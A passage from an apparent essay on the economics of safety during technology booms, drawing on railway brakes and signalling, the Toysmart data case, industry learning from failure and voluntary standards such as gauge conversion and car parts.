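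Aldrich adds that safety still got worse during economic booms, because firms ran their factories, mines and railways at full capacity and hired many new workers. Manufacturing injuries rose from 14.9 per million hours in 1939 to 18.6 in 1945. This rise came during a wartime boom in established industries, but fast hiring is also common in technology booms.

#### Can liability come too early?

Railways and steel mills were already in business when the law changed, but for a product that isn't yet on the market, strict liability could slow down the work that would make it safe. *Smart products* (Dawid and Muehlheusser, 2019) models a single company that develops a self-driving car, improves its safety through years of investment, and chooses when to launch. If the company has to pay a larger share of the cost of accidents, its cars eventually become safer, but it launches later and sells fewer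 of them. Each safety improvement then earns it less, so it invests more slowly in the early years. When the model uses figures from the American car market, the cars on sale are less safe than they would be under a milder rule at every date until the long run. If liability is strict enough, the company abandons the project.

Dawid and Muehlheusser find that a minimum safety standard for launch works better than strict liability, because it speeds up early investment. They also cite a survey by McGuire (1988) in which about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to make products safer, and an equal number said it had led them not to introduce new products.

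Delay looks more useful in Baumann and Heine's model, where several firms race for a patent and a faster project is more likely to produce a harmful product. Adding firms makes them all hurry, and higher damages slow them down. Baumann and Heine therefore suggest that when competition is fierce, a firm should pay more than the harm it caused. Their model resembles a boom more closely than a single-firm model does.

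Neither model includes a firm that can't pay the damages it owes. If a court doubles a $100 million judgment, a firm with $5 million in assets is no worse off. The heavier penalty affects only its richer competitors, which may respond by leaving the riskiest products to firms with few assets. Higher damages could therefore slow a race among established companies but have little effect on one among many start-ups.

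### What a failed firm leaves behind

A product can stay in use long after its maker has closed. If the maker released it with known faults and planned to repair them later, the repairs may never come. Customers' personal data also remain after the firm closes, and in a bankruptcy the data may be one of the few assets buyers want.

Toysmart.com, a toy shop near Boston, became the best-known case of the dot-com crash. It collected customers' names, addresses, billing details and shopping preferences, and their children's names and birthdays. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, the company had promised since September 1999 never to share this information with a third party. CNN Money's *FTC, Toysmart.com settle* (2000) reports that it closed in May 2000 after spending most of its cash. It then advertised its assets in *The Wall Street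 Journal*. InternetNews' *FTC Takes Toysmart to Court* lists these assets as the website address, the stock of toys, the office furniture and the details of more than 250,000 customers.

The FTC learned of the offer from TRUSTe, a non-profit that had let Toysmart display its privacy seal. The FTC sued on 10 July and settled with Toysmart within two weeks. The settlement allowed Toysmart to sell the list only with the whole website, and only to a buyer in a related business that agreed to keep the original promise. The commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Orson Swindle, one of the dissenters, objected to any sale because "never really means never".

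The settlement did not end the dispute, because state attorneys general thought even this kind of sale would break the promise. The bankruptcy judge declined to rule until a buyer appeared. InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case* reports that 44 states had intervened by the time all sides agreed on a different plan, in which a subsidiary of Disney, which owned 60% of Toysmart, would pay the creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed. An unnamed company had offered more than $100,000 for the list, but the creditors, who claimed about $25 million, accepted the smaller sum to avoid a long court fight. The judge approved the plan in early 2001. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) adds that Toysmart's lawyers had to keep the list until the creditors' claims were settled and then destroy it, so Disney never received it.

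Toysmart no longer had any reason to keep its promise to customers, but they got what it had promised because regulators threatened to sue and Disney, its rich owner, paid about 20 cents per customer to end the bad publicity. Most failed start-ups have no such owner. The parties settled before a court decided whether a privacy promise binds a bankrupt company, so the law remained unclear. A bankruptcy lawyer told InternetNews that neither privacy law nor bankruptcy law gave a clear answer.

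### Learning from other firms' failures

Failure can still make an industry safer if the remaining firms learn from it. Anne Miner and colleagues reviewed about 50 failures and near-failures in the histories of 33 industries. They concluded that a failure harms the business itself but can benefit the rest of the industry (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2000).

*Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, summarises a study by Madsen and Desai (2010) of more than 4,600 rocket launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. Madsen and Desai estimated that after a year, these organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success.

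NASA's shuttles show how differently an organisation can treat the same fault. In 2002 a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle *Atlantis* during launch, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little to investigate. The same thing happened to *Columbia* a few months later and killed its crew of seven. Investigators then reviewed 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

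*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) examined whether companies also learn from accidents at other companies, using the accident costs of large American freight railways from 1975 to 2001. Railways learned mainly from their own experience when their accident rate was close to the level they aimed for, and more from other railways when it was much better or worse.

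Both studies may exaggerate how much anyone learned. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) tested the usual statistical method, which predicts each outcome from the number of earlier successes and the number of earlier failures, on simulated data. Every attempt had the same 1% chance of failing, so there was nothing to learn, but the method still tended to find strong evidence of learning from failure.

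The reason is that any such record consists of runs of successes, each ending in one failure. Within a run, the failure always comes after the most successes, so successes seem to make failure more likely. Since the true risk is constant, the method has to offset this effect, and past failures therefore seem to reduce the risk. Bennett and Snyder list the railway and rocket studies as examples of similar methods, but they did not re-analyse either one, and extra controls can weaken the problem. With a better method, Bennett and Snyder found no direct evidence that surgeons learned from failed liver transplants.

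It therefore seems unwise to count on firms to learn by themselves. In *My Accident or Yours?* (2025), Dahlin and Baum return to American freight railways and find that they learned more from others' accidents than from their own. But the lessons reached them largely through outside investigators' recommendations and new regulations. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own". *No Firm Is an Island* (Madsen and Desai, 2018) likewise argues that after a serious failure, bodies that oversee a whole industry draw their own lessons and press firms to act on them.

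During a boom in a new technology, there is often no organization that investigates failures. A bankrupt start-up has neither the money nor a reason to pay for an investigation and publish it. Its creditors want whatever they can sell, and records of failed tests are worth little to them. Most start-ups close because they run out of money, so other firms learn more from the closures about costs and customers than about hazards.

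Firms can use a published investigation only if their products are similar enough to the one investigated. Freight railways run much the same trains and track, so they can learn from a broken rail on another railway's line. When every firm in a boom tries a different design, the industry has more chances of finding a safe one, but firms learn less from each other's accidents. Firms that buy the same component can all learn from its failure, if they hear about it.

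Surviving firms can give a misleading picture of whether a precaution is worthwhile. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* points out that people mostly observe firms that have lasted, so failures are missing from the sample. Suppose 100 firms refuse the $300,000 precaution and 100 buy it. After five years, about 90 of the first group and 95 of the second will have had no accident. A newcomer to the industry will see dozens of careless firms doing well and may decide that the precaution is a waste of money. The newcomer would need accident records that include closed firms to see that refusing the precaution doubles the risk.

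## Brakes, signals and inspection on the railways

British railway companies have had to report accidents to the government since 1840, and government inspectors have studied the causes. By the mid-1870s, engineers also had equipment that could prevent several common kinds of crash. But many companies did not install it until Parliament forced them to, after a disaster in 1889. Since the causes and remedies were known, the most likely reasons for the long delay are competition, cost and unfinished technology.

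### How the safeguards work

Byles (1910) argues in *The First Principles of Railway Signalling* that railways need signals because trains are heavy and fast, and because a train driver has to stop for an obstacle that a coachman could steer round. The first railways managed with few signals because they ran few trains. Staff cleared the line when the timetable showed that a train was due, and "policemen" stood at stations and junctions to wave the driver down if something was in the way.

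As traffic grew, companies kept trains apart by time, holding each one for some minutes after the last had left. This failed when a train broke down out of sight, because the next one still left on schedule and could run into the back of it. The *block system* prevents such collisions by keeping trains apart by distance. A company divides its line into sections, and a signalman lets a train into a section only after the signalman at the far end has telegraphed that the previous train is out.

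Early telegraph signalling depended on the signalmen at each end of a section understanding each other. On 25 August 1861, three trains left Brighton within seven minutes and came to a tunnel with a signalman and a telegraph at each end. A signal failed to change behind the first train, so the second followed it in, but its driver glimpsed a red flag, stopped and began to back out. The far signalman reported twice that the first train had left the tunnel. His colleague took the second message to mean that the second train had left too, and sent in the third. It hit the second train, and 23 people were killed.

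*Points* are movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. *Interlocking* joins the levers that move the points to the levers that work the signals, so that a signalman can't signal a clear route while the points lead somewhere else. Even a simple junction of two double-track lines has six levers, which can be set in 64 ways. Only 13 of these are safe, and interlocking prevents the other 51.

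A *continuous brake* lets the driver control the brakes on every carriage. Without one, the driver had to whistle for guards along the train to wind on their hand brakes. In English trials in 1875, trains with only hand brakes took 1,120 yards to stop from an average of 47 miles an hour. The royal commission behind the trials concluded that a train with good continuous brakes should need about 250 yards.

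An *automatic* continuous brake also applies itself if the train separates. The American inventor George Westinghouse achieved this in 1872 with a pipe of compressed air that holds the brakes off, so any break in the pipe puts them on. Its main rival in Britain, the simple vacuum brake, worked only when the engine created a vacuum to put the brakes on, so carriages that broke loose had no continuous brake.

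Automatic couplers join freight cars when one pushes against another. They protected railway workers, who previously had to step between moving cars to connect them. Air brakes protected freight crews too, because brakemen no longer had to ride on top of the cars to turn hand brakes.

### Inspectors who could only advise

The first railway inspector took up his post under the Railway Regulation Act of 1840, according to *175 years making Britain's railways safer* (2015), a short history by the rail regulator, ORR. The Peel Web's *Railway accidents* reprints what his department at the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for railways, reported in February 1842. Collisions in which one train or engine overtook another had fallen from 17 in the eight months from August 1840 to five in the next nine months. The department thought this drop too large to be chance and gave much of the credit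 to its inspector's advice, which included fixed signals at stations, better tail lamps and proper timetables. However, it was judging its own work, and the companies were also gaining experience. The measures were cheap, and companies seem to have accepted them without compulsion.

The Mania then spread railways across the country before better safeguards were ready. *The early British railway system, the Casson counterfactual* (Odlyzko, 2016) puts the network at 6,805 miles in 1853, a third of its length in 1913. Interlocking did not work well until about 1856. Under Acts of 1842 and 1871, an inspector could demand equipment before a new passenger line opened, but Byles explains that the Board had very little power over lines already in use. A line from the boom years could therefore keep its old arrangements for decades. After an accident, the Board could hold an inquiry and publish the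 findings, but it couldn't make the company act on them.

Some companies objected even to the rules for new lines. In June 1866 the Midland Railway formally protested against having to install interlocking before it could open a line, and declined all responsibility for the results.

Six years later, Lord Buckhurst told the House of Lords that 36 of the 61 collisions between following trains in the inspectors' latest report happened at least partly because the trains were not kept far enough apart. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he quoted the inspector Henry Tyler's complaint that inspectors had recommended the block system for many years "too much in vain". The South-Eastern Railway, which used the system, had no accident that needed investigating, though Buckhurst acknowledged that there might be other reasons for that.

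Parliament next tried disclosure. An 1873 law, listed in the Irish Statute Book as the *Railway Regulation Act (Returns of Signal Arrangements, Working, &c.)*, required companies to report how many of their junctions and sidings met the inspectors' usual requirements and how many did not.

The government also had experimental evidence on brakes. After a fatal accident at Shipton-on-Cherwell in 1874, the royal commission tested eight designs in about 70 runs over six days, and Westinghouse's automatic brake clearly won. In August 1877 the Board sent the companies five conditions for a good brake. It had to act instantly, apply itself in an accident, work on every vehicle, be in daily use and be made of durable materials. The Board hinted that it would ask Parliament to intervene if the companies did nothing.

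At the end of 1878, only about a sixth of British passenger locomotives and a fifth of carriages had continuous brakes of any kind. Companies had fitted them to some 1,200 more carriages in the previous six months, but 530 of those received the simple vacuum brake, which failed three of the five conditions. Directors liked its low price, and their engineers liked its simplicity. By June 1879 the London & North Western, the country's most important railway, had fitted over 2,000 carriages with an emergency brake that its own locomotive superintendent had helped invent and partly owned. The company carried on despite the Board's warning that it would bear a heavy responsibility if a better brake could have prevented an accident.

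In May 1877, after retiring as chief inspector, Tyler announced at a meeting that he might join Westinghouse's company. This gave opponents of official advice an argument against it, and critics at the meeting dismissed his paper on brakes as an advertisement.

#### Passenger deaths before the 1889 Act

Rail travel became much safer during these decades of resistance. The table uses Board of Trade returns and counts only passenger deaths from causes beyond the passengers' control.

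| Period | Passenger journeys per death |
|---|---|
| 1847–49 | about 5 million |
| 1870–77 | about 12 million |
| 1878 | 23.5 million |

The returns leave out journeys by season-ticket holders. Including them would raise the middle figure to 14.5 million. Rates for single years also vary widely, from one death in 5.5 million journeys in 1874 to one in 50 million in 1877. Even so, the risk per journey fell by roughly 80% in 30 years, while most carriages still lacked continuous brakes. Better signalling on busy lines probably accounts for part of the fall, but the returns don't separate its effect from those of better track, stronger carriages and more experienced staff.

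### Armagh and the 1889 Act

On 12 June 1889 a crowded Sunday school excursion train left Armagh, in the north of Ireland, and stalled on a steep hill. The crew uncoupled the train to take the front half on first. A transcript of the official report, on the website Sinton Family Trees, states that all 15 vehicles had the non-automatic vacuum brake. That brake could not hold the rear carriages once they were separated from the engine, and they rolled back down the hill into the next train. About 80 people died, more than three times the number of British passengers killed in all train accidents in 1878.

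The inspectors had recommended automatic brakes and the block system for years. An automatic brake would have held the carriages on the hill, and the block system would have kept the second train off that stretch of line.

Hansard records that six days after the accident, Michael Hicks Beach, the minister in charge of the Board of Trade, told the Commons he would consider legislation if the inspector blamed the brake. The Regulation of Railways Act became law on 30 August, 79 days after the collision. It let the Board order any company to adopt the block system, interlocking and continuous brakes on its passenger lines. The five conditions it set for the brakes, listed in the Irish Statute Book, are essentially the ones the Board had sent out in 1877.

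The Great Northern Railway of Ireland, which ran the Armagh train, lacked the block system on most of its track. A month after the accident, according to Hansard, an MP asked whether the company worked only 23 of its 518 miles on that system. Figures in Hansard for the end of 1890, which Hicks Beach accepted as substantially correct, show it in use on 14% of the company's double track and less than 9% of its single track. Interlocking met the inspectors' requirements in 125 of 473 cases. Companies had been required to report on these categories since 1873, so MPs could measure the gaps, but 17 years of disclosure had not closed them. By then the Board had ordered the company to finish all three safeguards by May 1892.

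Byles notes that the Board's orders did not define the block system or interlocking and left companies to choose their own methods. The law was much more specific about brakes, perhaps because companies had spent over a decade fitting brakes that failed to meet the Board's conditions.

### Companies that moved early

Most of the companies that first adopted the block system had more trains than they could handle without it. In 1870 the South-Eastern Railway ran about 650 trains a day through Cannon Street station in London. Trains on the Metropolitan Railway ran three and a third minutes apart on average. Without the block system, the busiest and most expensive stretches of English railway would have needed a second set of tracks.

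Interlocking saved money in a similar way. At Cannon Street, two men in a gallery above the tracks worked nearly 70 levers. The levers could in theory be set in millions of combinations, but the interlocking allowed only the 808 safe ones. Tyler thought that without it the signalmen would have had an accident within an hour.

These companies used part of the extra safety to run more trains, much as the labs in Gan's model used extra safety research to go faster. Some managers thought the benefit would disappear altogether because staff would grow careless relying on machines. Tyler replied that men made the most and the worst mistakes where they lacked proper equipment and had got used to taking risks. The fall in deaths per journey fits his view better than the managers'.

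### The United States

American railways had fewer signals, often for sensible reasons. Aldrich explains that long distances, a thin population and high wages led companies to build cheaply and economise on equipment and staff. They also carried more freight than British companies, and freight was more dangerous for workers. Byles points out that where trains are few and the staff know when to expect them, the danger of running without signals can be negligible.

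The danger grew when traffic increased and operating methods stayed the same. On one of the main railways of Massachusetts, a stationmaster held up his fingers to show each driver how many minutes ahead the last train was. In August 1871 an express ran into a late local train at Revere, near Boston, and 29 people died. The railway had barely used the telegraph to control its trains, and the express had only hand brakes.

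Managers in Massachusetts had defended hand brakes as the best available, but they quickly adopted continuous brakes after the Revere collision of 1871. The number of locomotives in the state with continuous brakes rose from 93 in 1872 to 313 in 1874, and by 1877 the state's railway commissioners considered the brake generally adopted. The state did not press companies to choose a particular design. From 1872 to 1879, one passenger died for about every 13 million journeys, close to the British rate of one for every 14.5 million in 1870–77. Massachusetts kept unusually good records, however, and nobody had reliable figures for the country as a whole.

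Freight trains got automatic air brakes much later than passenger trains. *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* (Usselman, 1984) reports that in 1889, 95% of passenger locomotives and 92% of passenger cars nationally had them, but fewer than 8% of freight cars did. (Usselman's note transposes the two passenger percentages.) Companies began to install both air brakes and automatic couplers on freight trains from 1888, after Westinghouse had adapted his brake to long freight trains and Ely Janney had developed the coupler. Aldrich says that the equipment made railways more productive as well as safer.

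The federal government's first railway accident statistics, published in 1889 and 1890, showed how many men died coupling cars and riding on top of them. In 1893 Congress passed the Safety Appliance Act, which required air brakes and automatic couplers. Aldrich calls it the first federal law intended mainly to make work safer. Many companies asked for more time to comply because the depression of the mid-1890s had left them short of money.

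Aldrich's death rates allow a comparison with Britain:

| Deaths per 1,000 workers a year | 1889 | 1895 | 1901 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All British railway workers | 1.14 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| All American railway workers | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.50 |
| British train crews and shunters | 4.26 | 3.22 | 2.21 |
| American train crews | 8.52 | 6.45 | 7.35 |
| – from coupling cars | 1.73 | 1.20 | 0.78 |
| – from working brakes | 3.25 | 2.44 | 2.03 |

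The new equipment seems to have worked. Between 1889 and 1901, the death rate from coupling among American train crews fell by 55%, almost to the British level of 0.74 per thousand, and the rate from braking fell by 38%. But their overall death rate fell by only 14%, because deaths from all other causes rose from 3.54 to 4.54 per thousand. The rate from other causes had dropped to 2.81 in 1895, so the whole rise came after that, when traffic would have been recovering from the depression.

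### Did competition cause the delay?

If competition kept companies from spending on safety, the safeguards should have spread fastest where companies had the least competition. Campbell and Turner measured how much competition companies faced in the 1840s. They removed each stretch of line between neighbouring stations from the network in turn and recalculated the shortest route between every pair of stations. If removing a stretch made some journeys impossible, the company had a monopoly on those journeys. Otherwise, the extra distance showed how good the alternative route was.

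| | 1843 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of line with no alternative | 67% | 29% |
| Typical extra distance by the best alternative | 22% | 6% |
| Established companies' routes with no alternative run by another company | 85% | 66% |

Competition increased during the Mania, but in 1850 established companies still had no outside rival on two-thirds of their routes. Competition was weakest on short journeys. For a journey of over 100 miles, the best alternative route was only 11% longer, but for one under ten miles it was typically more than ten times as long. Most passengers probably travelled short distances. According to Odlyzko, the average trip on the Manchester and Leeds Railway in 1843 was 14 miles.

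Campbell and Turner also found that minor branch lines faced the least competition. Companies adopted block working first on their busiest lines, which suggests that the lines with the most competition got it early and the branches got it late. The Armagh accident happened on a branch. If competition delayed safety measures, we would expect the opposite order of adoption, although the amount of traffic is probably the main reason for the pattern.

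Weak competition did not produce well-run companies later in the century either. In *Which Was the Best-Managed Railroad in Britain a Century Ago?*, Leunig, Crafts and Mulatu found that returns, productivity growth and cost efficiency fell at most British companies in the decades before the First World War. They blame managers who faced neither strong competition nor effective regulation. They did not measure safety, but their results give little reason to think that a monopoly would have bought brakes sooner.

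The boom could still have delayed safety improvements in two less direct ways. It left thousands of miles of line that the inspectors had no power to improve. It also reduced the established companies' profit per mile, which may have made managers less willing to pay for equipment that brought in no revenue.

### Who gained from the equipment?

Cost is a much better explanation for the order in which the safeguards spread. The block system saved railways the cost of extra track on crowded main lines, but on quiet branches it meant paying skilled signalmen at every section to prevent a collision that might never happen.

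The equipment was not expensive. The Board of Trade authorised the Great Northern of Ireland to raise £60,220 to comply with its order, or about £111 for each mile of its network. Odlyzko puts the capital cost of British railways at £38,900 a mile in 1853. Even if Irish lines had cost only a third as much, the safeguards would have added less than 1% to that cost. But the £60,220 excludes the signalmen's annual wages.

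A railroad's return on safety equipment also depended on who got hurt. A passenger accident could be very expensive. The Old Colony Railroad in Massachusetts had automatic signals on part of its line but had saved money by not covering a set of points at Wollaston. In October 1878 a train ran through those points, 21 people died, and the company lost more than $300,000.

Workers' injuries cost companies far less. *No Good Reason for the Government to Interfere* (Esbester, 2006) describes how British courts, like American ones, usually denied compensation to railway workers, which removed the financial reason to protect them. Parliament passed no law specifically about their safety between 1825 and 1893. Company directors who sat in Parliament helped to block legislation, and the companies kept promising voluntary improvements. In 1899, British railway accidents killed 582 workers and injured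 15,584.

This difference in liability fits the American figures for 1889, when 92% of passenger cars but under 8% of freight cars had automatic brakes. The economist Albert Fishlow, whom Usselman cites, thought that companies had good economic reasons to delay freight brakes, because brakes raised productivity much less than improvements such as steel rails. Usselman replies that managers at the time did not know how brakes would affect productivity. He puts more weight on the fact that freight cars travelled over many companies' lines, so a company gained little from fitting automatic brakes to its own cars if they ran in trains with other companies' cars that lacked them.

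The exceptions support this view. Western companies such as the Union Pacific and the Santa Fe adopted freight air brakes early. They had steep mountain routes, and several had owners in common, which made it easier to act together. The Pennsylvania Railroad bought air brakes for cars that carried livestock, a valuable cargo.

Cost explains only part of the delay. British companies had to pay when they injured passengers, yet most carriages still had no continuous brake in 1878. Disagreement about designs and managers' loyalty to their own inventions also slowed adoption.

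### Was the technology ready?

Some caution was reasonable, because the early safeguards created dangers of their own. Interlocking moved the levers into signal boxes, so a signalman could shift the points under a passing train without seeing the train. According to Byles, an accident at Wigan in 1873 led engineers to add a bar that a train's wheels held down, locking the points until the train had passed. Some signals dropped to "all right" when a rod broke, until an accident in about 1886 led companies to balance the arms differently. At night a white light meant the line was clear, so a signal with a broken red glass could send a driver into danger.

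Freight brakes had a more serious fault. Air left the pipe only at the front of the train, so the front cars braked first and those behind ran into them. Trials on the Burlington railway in 1886 and 1887 exposed the problem, and Westinghouse solved it within months with a wider pipe and a new valve on each car. Companies began to fit the improved brakes to their freight trains soon afterwards, so immature technology is a good explanation for why they waited until 1887.

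Immature technology is a poor explanation for the delay in fitting automatic brakes to British passenger trains after 1875. Opponents said that the brakes were too complicated and would keep stopping trains for no reason. In the second half of 1878, the North Eastern Railway ran 138,000 miles with them and recorded eight such stops, each of three to five minutes. Stops were more frequent across ten companies in the first half of 1879, at one in about 6,600 miles, partly because many of the staff were new to the equipment. In 1889, Parliament required brakes that met conditions a design on the market had already met in 1877.

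### Would more planning in 1845 have helped?

The government came closest to planning the whole railway network in 1844 and 1845, when a department of the Board of Trade reviewed proposed lines and advised Parliament on which to approve. It closed the review in July 1845, at the height of the Railway Mania. Mark Casson, an economic historian, argued in *The World's First Railway System* that keeping and strengthening the review would have avoided great waste. He designed an alternative network that would have served the Britain of 1914 as well as the actual one did, with 13,000 miles of line instead of 20,000 and about three-quarters of the construction cost.

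Odlyzko accepts most of Casson's estimate of the waste but doubts that officials in 1845 would have avoided it. Almost everyone then believed that railways would earn most of their money by linking big cities, preferably in straight lines. The prime minister, Robert Peel, was enthusiastic about these "direct" lines, and the department itself recommended one. The Manchester and Leeds Railway had expected its average passenger to travel 31 miles, more than twice the real figure. Odlyzko also found no railway prospectus from before 1850 that expected traffic to keep growing, so planners would hardly have prepared for the traffic of 1914. The department also had no railway engineer.

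Experts at the time disagreed about how much money had been wasted, but some shared Odlyzko's doubts about planning. The engineer John Hawkshaw told a meeting in 1852 that the government would have imposed "rigid unbending straight lines". None of the leading engineers who took part is recorded as objecting. They may have been biased, since private companies gave them most of their work.

Odlyzko's evidence about the end of the review is less convincing. Parliament approved 49% of the schemes it considered in both 1845, when it had the department's advice, and 1846, when it did not. But it considered more than twice as many schemes in 1846, so it passed more than twice as many railway acts. The two sides also disagree about the department's influence. Odlyzko says Parliament departed from the department's advice in few cases, while Campbell and Turner report that Parliament ignored more than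 a third of its recommendations.

This dispute is about the network's cost and layout, and relates to safety only indirectly. A smaller network would have carried more trains on each line, which would have made collisions more likely but also given companies an earlier reason to pay for block working. Nobody has estimated which effect would have been larger. Odlyzko's argument that officials knew too little to plan well in 1845 doesn't apply to brakes in 1877, because by then the government had measured stopping distances for eight competing designs.

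## How competing firms agree on safety standards

Competing firms sometimes set standards without a law like the one Parliament passed to end the argument over British brakes. This is easiest when a standard lets their products work together. Each firm benefits from adopting a *compatibility standard*, such as a track width, once enough others have adopted it. But a *safety standard*, such as a rule that brakes must apply themselves when a train separates, may cost a firm more than it saves, while passengers and bystanders get much of the benefit.

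### Two payoff tables

Suppose two railways lie end to end and both use a wider track than the rest of the country. Narrowing the track would cost each railway £3 million. Through trains would earn each an extra £5 million, but only if both convert. The table shows the change in each railway's profit, in millions of pounds.

| | B converts | B keeps its track |
|---|---|---|
| **A converts** | A +2, B +2 | A −3, B 0 |
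| **A keeps its track** | A 0, B −3 | A 0, B 0 |

Both railways gain if both convert, but each will convert only if it expects the other to. Once they have agreed to convert, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so a meeting and a date may be all they need. Coordination is harder with more firms. Railway A should convert if it thinks B is more than 60% likely to. If the through traffic depended on ten railways all converting, each would have to think that each of the other nine was about 95% likely to convert.

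Now suppose the two railways are deciding whether to buy better brakes, again for £3 million each. Each railway's brakes would prevent £8 million of harm. Half would fall on injured people who can't get compensation. The other half would fall equally on the two railways, because an accident on either line frightens passengers away from both.

| | B buys brakes | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A buys brakes** | A +1, B +1 | A −1, B +2 |
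| **A doesn't** | A +2, B −1 | A 0, B 0 |

Each railway is £1 million better off without the brakes, whatever the other does. Both would gain from an agreement to buy them, but each would also gain from breaking the agreement, so somebody has to inspect the trains and punish a railway that cheats. If ten railways shared the lost business, each would save only £400,000 by fitting its own brakes, and the gain from cheating would rise to £2.6 million.

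If the industry bore only £2 million of the £8 million cost of accidents, buying brakes would lose the railways money even if both did it. Better enforcement wouldn't help, because they wouldn't want to make the agreement. Only a government, or a customer powerful enough to insist, would have a reason to require the brakes.

### American railways

American railway officials tried several times, before and after the Civil War, to agree on common equipment and operating rules. Most of their associations published a burst of reports and then faded without reforming anything, according to Schwantes, in *Knowledge Generation, Managerial Reform, and Self-Regulation in the Nineteenth-Century American Railroad Industry*.

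Early railways had no immediate financial reason to adopt common operating rules. Secrecy was not the obstacle, since most railways had a local monopoly and exchanged technical information freely, as Usselman (1999) explains in *Patents, Engineering Professionals, and the Pipelines of Innovation*. They could also act together when money was at stake. When several judges began to make railways pay patent holders three times what an invention had saved them, the leading companies formed associations to share the legal costs. Adopting common operating rules would have required a company to retrain its staff, with little benefit while its trains stayed on its own lines.

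In the late 1870s and 1880s, companies began to share tracks and equipment, and the differences between their rules became dangerous. The Pennsylvania Railroad used an existing body, the General Time Convention, to write common rules based largely on its own practice, so it had the least to change. Schwantes describes a mixture of persuasion and pressure, after which railways across the country adopted the rules quickly during the 1890s. Once companies shared tracks, their rules had to be compatible as well as safe, because a careful company was still at risk if another company's crew read its signals differently. But it also took a powerful railway to push the rules through. Couplers and freight brakes, by contrast, came into general use only under the 1893 Act.

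#### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

Track gauge, the distance between the rails, was more purely a matter of compatibility. By the early 1880s most American railways used a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches, but about 70% of southern track was 5 feet wide. Where the two gauges met, workers lifted each freight car with a steam hoist and changed the wheels and chassis beneath it. Incompatibility was also a safety problem, because the mismatched cars damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves.

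On 31 May and 1 June 1886, southern railways stopped their trains and moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of line. The new gauge, 4 feet 9 inches, matched the Pennsylvania Railroad's and was close enough to the national standard for trains to run on both. According to Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, these railways belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which had fixed freight rates since 1875. Members agreed on the conversion at the cartel's annual convention in July 1885 and settled the details the following February.

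The cartel made the change easier by giving the railways a place to agree on a gauge and a date, which solves the problem in the first payoff table, and by letting them keep the savings. In Gross's model, railways that compete on the same route cut their rates until shippers receive the whole saving, so none can recover the cost of conversion. In the invented example, shippers would get the £5 million and each railway would lose £3 million.

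The freight records fit this account. On the shorter routes, where the delay at the border had mattered most, the railways' share of traffic rose from 40% to 56% as traffic shifted from steamships. Freight rates stayed the same on 34 of the 36 routes with price records and rose slightly on the other two. Total shipments grew no faster on the shorter routes than on the longer ones. By the end of June, shares in the Louisville & Nashville, a large railway on the border, had gained 17 percentage points more than expected from the market's overall movement. The railways therefore seem to have kept most of the benefit.

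The conversion cost at least $1.2 million. One railway spent about 1.6 times what it had been paying each year to deal with the difference in gauge, so it could recover the money in under two years, even without new traffic. Other railways might therefore have converted without a cartel. Two lines between the Midwest and the South converted on their own in 1881 and 1885. Gross accepts that the rest might have followed eventually, though perhaps more slowly and in smaller groups, so the cartel explains the speed of the change better than why it happened.

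### Car parts

Over a hundred American firms entered the car industry between about 1903 and 1918, according to *Suppliers and Product Development in the Early American Automobile Industry* (Hochfelder and Helper, 1996). Nearly all of them assembled cars from motors, transmissions and chassis bought from suppliers. In 1916, 109 builders offered 177 models, and 12 of the builders used motors from the same supplier, Continental.

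Langlois and Robertson (1989), in *Explaining Vertical Integration*, give two reasons why carmakers bought parts instead of making them. Most were short of capital, and customers had not yet settled on one kind of car, so building a factory for one design was risky. These firms had the most to gain from standard parts, because they could buy the same part elsewhere if a supplier closed or fell behind. Suppliers could also make one size in bulk for many customers. Ford had less need for standard parts because it made more and more of its own. Thompson (1954), in *Intercompany Technical Standardization in the Early American Automobile Industry*, also links the growth of shared standards to changes in business conditions.

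The industry's engineers wrote the standards through a professional body, the Society of Automobile Engineers. In 1916 it published a list of standard names for car parts to prevent delays in supplying spares. Engineers and service staff from several leading manufacturers drafted the list. A specialist group approved it first, followed by the standards committee, the society's council and the members. Large firms therefore had much influence over the drafting, even where small ones stood to gain more. Firms didn't have to use the names, but repairs would have been slower for those that didn't.

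Common names and sizes do not ensure that a part is strong enough for the car. Some early assemblers fitted axles that were too small and broke. Stranded drivers blamed the axle maker as readily as the car maker, so one supplier, Timken-Detroit, began asking builders for the car's weight and engine power. In 1917 it announced that it would not deliver axles without an assurance that the finished car would match the drawings. Its sales manager, Eugene Lewis, had learned to distrust customers' figures. The designers of one car insisted on a weight far below his estimate of 4,000 pounds, and the finished car weighed 4,400.

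Hochfelder and Helper found that 35 car makers bought Timken's axles in 1910. By 1916, 21 of them had left the industry, nine were still customers, three had changed suppliers and two made their own axles. A supplier that outlasts most of its customers has more reason to protect its name than they do. In Tsoy's model, the supplier of a shared AI model spends too little on safety because much of the benefit goes to its customers. Timken had a stronger incentive to make safe axles because drivers could see whose axle had broken. It could also refuse to sell to a car maker.

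That kind of control depends on assemblers needing the supplier. By 1920 Ford and General Motors made three-quarters of the cars sold in the United States, and both were bringing design and production in-house.

### Web encryption

Web encryption is a safety feature that firms adopted largely because their products had to work together. Netscape designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), a set of rules that a browser and a website follow to encrypt what they send each other. It used the first version only internally and released the second with its early browsers. The flaw that Goldberg and Wagner found in 1995 was in how Netscape's browser chose its keys, but version 2 of the rules also had weaknesses. The browser and the website began by comparing lists of the encryption methods they supported. Nothing protected these lists, so an attacker between them could delete the strong methods and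 leave only weak ones.

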